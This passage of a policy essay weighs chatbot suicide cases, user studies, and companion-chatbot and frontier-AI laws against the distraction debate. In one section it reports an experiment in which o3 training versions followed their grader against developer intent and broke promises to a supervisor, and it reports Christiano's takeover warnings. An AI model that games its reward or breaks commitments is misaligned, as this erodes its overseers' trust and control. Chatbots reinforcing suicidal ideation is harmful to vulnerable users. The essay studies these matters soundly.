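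Rotenberg draws support from Stuart Russell on people's ability to override an AI system at any time, Geoffrey Hinton on the persuasive power of generative models, and Yoshua Bengio on international agreements to restrict high-risk capabilities. Rotenberg does not mention extinction. The comparison with Russell is loose because a companion app leaves its users reluctant to switch it off, while the company that runs it can do so whenever it likes. Replika's users saw the company's control when it cut back the app's emotional features. Still, in both cases people could lose practical control of something they are formally free to stop. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues more generally for treating such problems together, with no sharp boundary between catastrophic risks and other harms.

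The Future of Life Institute, whose 2023 pause letter Gebru, Bender and their *Stochastic Parrots* co-authors had criticised as fearmongering, spent much of 2026 on chatbots and children. In February it launched a campaign for AI regulation, starting in five states, that could cost up to $8 million. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) includes a statement from Megan Garcia that machines "designed to get more clicks for money" should not be caring for children. In March the institute agreed to work with Florida on training for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI products (Hardin, 2026, *Governor DeSantis Directs Florida State Agencies to Partner*). It published a model state bill, the *Safe AI for Kids Act*, in July, and has also commented on the European Commission's proposed KIDS Act.

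Meia Chita-Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, said in the Florida announcement that evidence shows "again and again" that these systems lead to suicidal, delusional and violent ideation. Her claim overstates the research, though the reporting form could add a little evidence.

The broad coalition that signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) includes the institute, Rotenberg's centre and the Center for Humane Technology, where Carlton works. Pause AI and ControlAI, which campaign against superintelligence, also signed, as did teachers' and actors' unions.

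Some opponents think the concern for children is a cover. *The AI Safety Racket*, from the partisan American newsletter The Dossier, accuses groups with money from effective altruism of using children to pass rules for frontier AI. Effective altruism is a philanthropic movement that has funded much research on existential risk. The main example is a Utah bill, HB 286. Supporters presented it as a child-safety measure, and parents testified about chatbots. According to The Dossier, though, it targeted developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models exceeded a computing-power threshold. The newsletter adds that Encode AI, which the Future of Life Institute helps fund, gave $10,000 to the sponsor's campaign five days before he introduced the bill.

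Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, had already argued publicly for something like this strategy. In *AI & Child Safety*, written soon after the Raine suit, Leicht said the attention to child safety made it a promising time for wider rules on frontier AI. Leicht thinks narrow fixes would fail anyway, because children get around age checks, and companies can then blame the child or the parents when something goes wrong. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* reports similar views from people on both sides of the supposed divide. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, would include risks to children in federal transparency and auditing requirements. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media wants companies to test AI products before children use them, and thinks the same testing would help with other dangers.

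These pieces predate The Dossier's attack, so they address it only indirectly, but they show that a person can sincerely want both kinds of protection. Part of the complaint about HB 286 is still valid, because a $500 million revenue threshold would probably miss small companion apps such as Chai. Parents who testified for the bill might therefore have gained little protection from the products that worried them most.

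### Does talk of extinction distract?

In 2023 critics accused existential-risk researchers of drawing attention away from present harms, and three years later another critic, in the Dossier, accused them of exploiting those harms. The best direct test of the 2023 claim is Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. Participants in the first and third experiments were all American, and those in the second were half American and half British. Each treatment group read five headlines with short introductions about either AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group read none. Participants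 then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

If extinction headlines distract people from immediate harms, reading them should lower the ratings people give those harms. The table gives the change in average ratings among people who read those headlines, compared with the control group.

| Rating | Earlier study | Third study |
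|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (first study) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (first study) | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (second study), not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (second study), borderline | +0.11, not significant |

Only one result, a drop of 0.42 in the second study, points towards distraction, and its p-value is 0.051 after adjustment for the number of hypotheses tested. The drop did not recur in the larger third study. In every group of that study, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

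In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that talking about distant dangers does not automatically make people less alert to current ones. That fairly summarizes the study, which was about public concern. But Hanna and Bender's complaint was mainly about policymakers, and a survey of the public cannot show how legislators spend their time, which research gets funded or what newspapers leave out. The experiments also predate the first American lawsuit over a companion-chatbot death.

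Evidence about institutions is weaker. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds the distraction claim largely unsupported, citing Grunewald (2023), who found that policymakers and the public were not ignoring current harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* treats regulatory attention, expertise and funding as open questions, and cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Attention to both dangers can rise even if one takes some attention from the other, so the trends alone cannot show whether the distraction claim is true.

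Events since 2025 make it harder to believe that warnings about superintelligence distract much from present harms, at least those from chatbots. Transformer describes a cross-party Senate bill, Federal Trade Commission inquiries into seven technology firms and the families' lawsuits, all while those warnings continued. Weiss credits concern for children with bringing safety into a debate that had been about beating China.

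In Utah, combining child protection and existential risk in one bill may have harmed child protection more than talk of extinction did. The White House told legislators that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, and the bill, including its provisions on children, died without a floor vote in March 2026. A narrower bill might have survived, though nobody can know that.

### Whether "speculative" still fits

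Those who make the distraction claim also assume that present harms are real while catastrophe is guesswork. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday", and even Hoes and Gilardi call the existential-risk narrative "largely speculative". *Big bang, low bar* replies to the editorial that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. That argument holds even if the risk is speculative, but some researchers now think the danger is close.

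Paul Christiano, who recently joined OpenAI's board, led the early work on reinforcement learning from human feedback. This method trains models on people's ratings, which helps explain sycophancy. In Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge, and that anyone trying to stop them would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026). He puts the risk over the next year at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

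Christiano's worry resembles what happened with GPT-4o. Training rewards models for scoring well, which is different from making them try to help, and models are learning to exploit the difference. In an interview with Patel (2026), *Paul Christiano*, he expected better grading to help for the next few generations of models, but gave no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence. These odds are one expert's judgement, and there have been no AI takeovers to check them against. Christiano sits on OpenAI's board, which could support Bender's view of doomerism as hype, but he also wants AI companies to stop their work on better algorithms "right now", which is hard to explain as promotion.

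There is now experimental evidence for the mechanism Christiano describes. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a single training run. They asked whether a model does what its developers intend or what it expects its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, to reward. The two normally coincide, so an observer cannot tell which the model is following. To separate them, the team trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

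Both copies then faced a coding task that made them choose between finishing the work and keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor. In a version from late in training, the copy that had learned that the grader rewarded completion broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that had learned that it rewarded honesty. In an earlier version the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during training.

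OpenAI had not released these versions or given them safety training. Højmark and colleagues also note that a model may behave differently in ordinary chat. Even so, the experiment showed that training can produce a model that follows its grader against its developers' wishes, and that more training can strengthen this tendency. That part of the catastrophe case is therefore hard to call speculative. The experiment did not test whether such a model could seize power and resist correction, and a takeover within three years remains a forecast.

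Present-harms scholars can still object to language such as "breaking a promise". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that human-like descriptions may make speculative agents seem vivid, though researchers have yet to establish how much this matters. The objection mostly does not apply to Højmark and colleagues, because they define reward-seeking by how a model's behaviour changes with what it has learned about the grader, which requires no claim about consciousness or feeling. Present-harms scholars have a stronger argument about responsibility. OpenAI chose the rewards, ran the training and decides which models to sell. A company that knows its training methods can produce unwanted behaviour has less excuse for releasing a product without checking for it.

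## Whether the deaths justify regulating products first

A company can inexcusably skip a safety check and still not have caused a death. Lawyers in toxic-substance cases distinguish general causation, which means that a product can cause a certain kind of injury, from specific causation, which means that it caused a particular person's injury. The chatbot cases offer unusually detailed evidence on specific causation because the logs preserve months of the user's conversations with the chatbot. But even a complete log cannot show what Adam Raine would have done without ChatGPT.

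Fraser and colleagues call the deaths sentinel events and point to features that recur in cases on several platforms. The exchanges were emotionally intense, the chatbot seemed human, its replies reinforced harmful or delusional beliefs, and nothing effectively referred the user to another person. This pattern cannot establish general causation. The cases became public because they ended badly, and nobody knows how often the same features occur in conversations that end harmlessly.

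Base rates also make the deaths hard to interpret. Worldwide, about nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users would die by suicide each year even if the software affected nobody. A long list of users who died is therefore weak evidence that the software caused deaths. But the small number of known cases is not strong evidence of safety either. If ChatGPT raised the risk by just 1%, about 700 more people would die each year, and the increase would not be visible in national statistics.

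Fraser and colleagues' figure of more than a million suicide-related conversations a week should be a count of people. They treat OpenAI's 0.15% as a share of interactions, but OpenAI's October 2025 post gives it as a share of weekly active users, which comes to 1.2 million people whose conversations include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The number of conversations could be higher. OpenAI produced the estimate with its own detection methods and warned that such rare conversations are hard to measure.

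Whether ChatGPT harmed any of those people depends on what would have happened otherwise. In *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) define harm by comparison with both a world without the companion and a world with a more responsibly designed one. A chatbot might leave a lonely man better off than no chatbot would, but worse off than a version that encouraged him to call his brother. Critics of the lawsuits tend to argue about the world without chatbots, while product law is more concerned with the better-designed one, because a design-defect case often depends on whether a safer design was feasible.

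### Studies of users

In a 2025 trial, Guingrich and Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on people's social health or relationships. Participants who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their relationships, but the researchers had not randomised how human it seemed to them. The sessions were also much shorter than the conversations described in the lawsuits.

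The OpenAI and MIT study of loneliness randomised whether people typed or spoke and what they talked about, but not how long they talked.

More studies appear in *AI Chatbots* (August 2026), a report by the Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises Virginia's legislature. In one, researchers assigned members of a representative sample of 3,000 people to different chatbots. Those who received uncritical affirmation felt that later conversations with people took more effort, and they were less satisfied with their real social lives. This experiment is the most useful for product law because it varied a design feature, although lower satisfaction is a much milder harm than suicide.

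Two other studies examined how chatbots respond to users in crisis. One team simulated conversations between adolescents in trouble and 25 chatbots, and found that general assistants responded appropriately more than 80% of the time, compared with 22.2% for companion products. Another team analysed over 390,000 messages from 19 people who said chatbots had seriously harmed them. When these users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in almost 10%. Those rates cannot be generalised to ordinary users because the researchers recruited people who reported harm.

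Chatbots built to treat depression and anxiety have also shown benefits, improving symptoms after two months, but the advantage was negligible by three months.

No ethical trial could expose suicidal people to a chatbot suspected of making them worse, so the evidence on deaths will probably stay indirect. JCOTS found little support for causal claims about whole populations but still recommended legislation, comparing chatbots with other unsafe products that governments have regulated after documented injuries to individuals. That position is reasonable for a legislature, which can require a precaution that imposes little burden when the mechanism of harm is plausible, but a plaintiff seeking damages has to show that the product contributed to a particular death.

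### The case against liability

Jess Miers, who teaches law at the University of Akron, and Ray Yeh, a student there, argue in *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem* that lawsuits could leave distressed people with less help. They also start from a figure of over a million people a week, but it counts people who use general chatbots for emotional support, and they take it as a sign of unmet need. Nearly half of Americans with a known mental health condition never seek treatment. Some fear it would hurt their careers, and others worry that a crisis line will send the police. In a study of more than 1,000 Replika users, 30 said the app had helped them avoid suicide.

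Miers and Yeh argue that a company cannot tell in advance which conversation will precede a death. If it may be liable for any of them, its safest policy is to respond to every mention of distress by referring the user to 988, the American crisis line, or ending the conversation. This deepens some people's shame or hopelessness. Others already know the number and will go somewhere with less oversight, as Miers and Yeh say happened when social media companies hid discussions of suicide. They want lawmakers to consider a liability shield like Section 230.

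The technology blog Techdirt supports them in *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide*. The article cites a ruling against the online service Prodigy, from before Section 230, that exposed companies to more liability for moderating users' posts than for doing nothing. It warns that courts may now punish developers for trying to handle mental health conversations well. An earlier Techdirt article, *Before We Blame AI For Suicide*, questions whether chatbots cause suicides. It notes that about half of people who die by suicide denied any intent in the preceding week or month, and that even specialists often fail to predict it. It concedes that a chatbot can make a crisis worse.

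The point about prediction is weaker for chatbots than for doctors. Many patients hide their intentions from a psychiatrist, but the 1.2 million people in OpenAI's estimate had stated theirs explicitly. A company in that position mainly has to respond well to what it has already detected. One reader commented under the earlier article that nobody can know whether an AI caused a suicide, but "What we can know is whether they were negligent". This is only partly right, because a negligence claim also requires causation.

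The Prodigy comparison is also imperfect because, as Jain argues, a chatbot's words are the company's own output. A broad shield would give a developer that never tested long conversations the same protection as one that did. Lawmakers could make protection conditional on testing, but neither Miers and Yeh nor Techdirt spells out what a company would have to do to qualify.

The companies' behaviour so far offers some evidence for each side. After families sued, Character Technologies closed open-ended chat to minors, the kind of retreat Miers and Yeh predict. OpenAI promised better safeguards on the day the Raines sued, which suggests that lawsuits can also produce improvements. The Replika testimony deserves some weight, but it has no comparison group, and people who had bad experiences with the app may have stopped using it.

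In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, Ambrose (2026) warns against "moral panic". Ambrose thinks legislators are copying failed social media rules, and opposes age checks for everyone, bans for minors, mandatory time limits and what Ambrose calls scapegoating sycophancy. Yet Ambrose sees a "clear need" for effective chatbot regulation after the suicides of children, and wants lawmakers to address how chatbots handle children's suicidal thoughts.

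Ambrose therefore disagrees with Dignum and colleagues about which rules would work. Dignum and colleagues want time limits and no simulated care. JCOTS responds to the call for patience by pointing to social media, where voluntary measures largely failed and companies withheld the data that researchers needed. Its proposals include break reminders every two hours, reports of adverse incidents and a review of any new law after a year.

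### Three laws applied to the Raine case

In 2025 New York and then California passed laws on companion chatbots. California also passed SB 53, a law on frontier models. None of the three was in force when Adam Raine died in April 2025, so applying them to his case is hypothetical. The comparison below uses the laws as enacted in 2025, on the assumptions that his parents' allegations are true and, for New York's law, that the family lived there.

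| | SB 243 (California) | Companion law (New York) | SB 53 (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Operators of chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Operators of systems designed to simulate a relationship | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Main duty | Maintain a protocol to prevent suicidal content and refer users to crisis services | Make reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal thoughts | Publish safety information and report critical incidents |
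| Does it reach the alleged facts? | Probably | Doubtful | No |
| Who can sue | Injured people | Attorney general | Attorney general; employees over retaliation |

SB 243 probably covers ChatGPT because its definition depends on what a chatbot can do. The law exempts software used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, and the Raines allege that their son used ChatGPT as a confidant. OpenAI could still contest this, and JCOTS notes concerns that the exemptions may exclude mainstream chatbots.

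The duty itself would be harder to apply. OpenAI could defend itself well on crisis services by citing its referrals to help. SB 243 also requires a company to maintain a protocol aimed at preventing the kind of replies that Adam's parents allege, but it is unclear whether the company breaks the law if that protocol fails in long conversations. The extra protections for minors, including a reminder every three hours to take a break, apply only if the operator knows the user's age.

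If the Raines proved that a violation of SB 243 caused the injury, they could recover actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, presumably by suing through their son's estate. The law leaves other claims intact, so they could still pursue their current product-liability and negligence claims.

New York's definition is narrower because it covers only software that retains information about the user, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a personal dialogue. ChatGPT's memory and the alleged conversations meet the first and third requirements, but its follow-up questions may not count as unprompted or as being about emotions. Even if they did, only the attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, so the family would have to rely on ordinary tort law.

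SB 53 clearly applies to OpenAI as a company, but it hardly applies to what happened to Adam. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The eleven suicides Public Citizen counted would not qualify even together, because they followed separate conversations. SB 243, in turn, would do nothing about a model that helped someone make a biological weapon.

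### Do the two kinds of law compete?

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which regulates frontier AI developers, on 29 September 2025 and SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, two weeks later. New York also enacted both kinds of law that year, adding the RAISE Act for frontier developers in December. This is evidence against a strong form of the distraction claim, in which lawmakers who attend to catastrophic risk have no attention left for other harms. It is weaker evidence against the idea that each kind of law would have been stronger without the other.

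Both California laws fell short of what their advocates had wanted. JCOTS reports that many groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after legislators made changes the industry had asked for, including exemptions for smart speakers and video games. On the day Newsom signed SB 243, he vetoed AB 1064, which would have restricted children's access to companion chatbots more tightly, because he thought it might keep minors off AI tools entirely. Neither the changes to SB 243 nor the veto appears to have resulted from pressure by existential-risk researchers.

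SB 53 followed SB 1047, a tougher frontier-model bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, partly because it regulated models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them. That objection resembles the case for regulating products first.

The Trump administration offered to support online safety laws, including the Kids Online Safety Act, if Congress would block state AI laws, Stan (2026) reported in June in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety*. Such a deal could give up state frontier-model laws to protect children, the reverse of what the distraction claim predicts. It could also override state chatbot laws, so present-harms scholars have reason to distrust it too.

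An executive order of December 2025 discouraged burdensome state AI laws but exempted child safety, and JCOTS says several states concentrated on minors for that reason. Adults received less attention, although JCOTS found documented harms among them too.

### Companion or general chatbot?

The Virginia study concludes that the distinction between "AI companions" and general chatbots used for companionship is not meaningful for policy. It cites a survey in which ChatGPT was the favourite among British teenagers who use AI companions, and a UK government report in which only 5% of people seeking emotional support from AI used a product marketed for companionship. A law limited to apps marketed as companions would therefore miss most of the use that worries its supporters.

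The same study also contains the best evidence for keeping some distinction. The gap between 80% and 22.2% in the test of 25 chatbots suggests that companion products deserve closer scrutiny, even if a law should not cover them alone. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies have also lobbied over definitions, trying to write state rules that exempt some of their main products.

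If marketing cannot define the product, "regulate the product, not the model" becomes harder to apply. The principle works for session limits, stored memories and crisis referrals, because the company running the app can change these without retraining the model. It also assigns responsibility sensibly in the Belgian case, where Chai ran the app on GPT-J, a model others had built and released. Sycophancy is harder to regulate this way because it comes at least partly from training. JCOTS wants companies to offer a default model with limited sycophancy, and to comply, a developer might have to change how it trains the model.

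Congress could turn this ambiguity into a legal problem. A draft House bill from June would require large developers to address catastrophic risks and would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Under that wording, a state could probably still require crisis referrals. A judge would have to decide whether a rule against sycophancy was a consumer product standard, which might still be enforceable, or a restriction on training, which might not. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about advanced AI.

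A more workable rule would assign each duty to whoever can carry it out. The app's operator would be responsible for memory and referrals, and the developer for behaviour that comes from training. OpenAI would have both sets of duties for ChatGPT, since it is both developer and operator. This rule would keep the present-harms scholars' emphasis on products while also covering defects that begin in the model. It would not replace frontier-model law, because some of the dangers that SB 53 covers could arise before a company sells anything to the public.

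### The law in December 2026

By the end of July, governors had signed 16 chatbot bills in 2026, according to JCOTS. Several states had modelled their proposals on SB 243, and these typically included reminders that the chatbot is not human, crisis protocols and enforcement by the attorney general. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) has since counted nearly 126 bills in 37 states. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Newsom signed further protections for children in September, including limits on chatbot sessions. One of Dignum and colleagues' proposals has thus become law in some form, against Ambrose's advice.

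Congress has moved more slowly. On 29 June, the House passed a package on children's online safety that would require chatbots to identify themselves to minors as non-human, offer crisis resources and suggest a break after three hours. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) described the package's future as unclear. A Senate committee later advanced four proposals of its own, and several senators called the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

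Senate negotiators have also tried to put both kinds of protection in one bill. Their September draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. In late November, EPIC, the civil-liberties group behind the model chatbot bill, was still contesting federal attempts to override state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) shows.

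Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) say in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that it is not yet clear what Congress will do about AI, and they think the states may move faster. Bills the current Congress has not passed will lapse when the new one meets in January.
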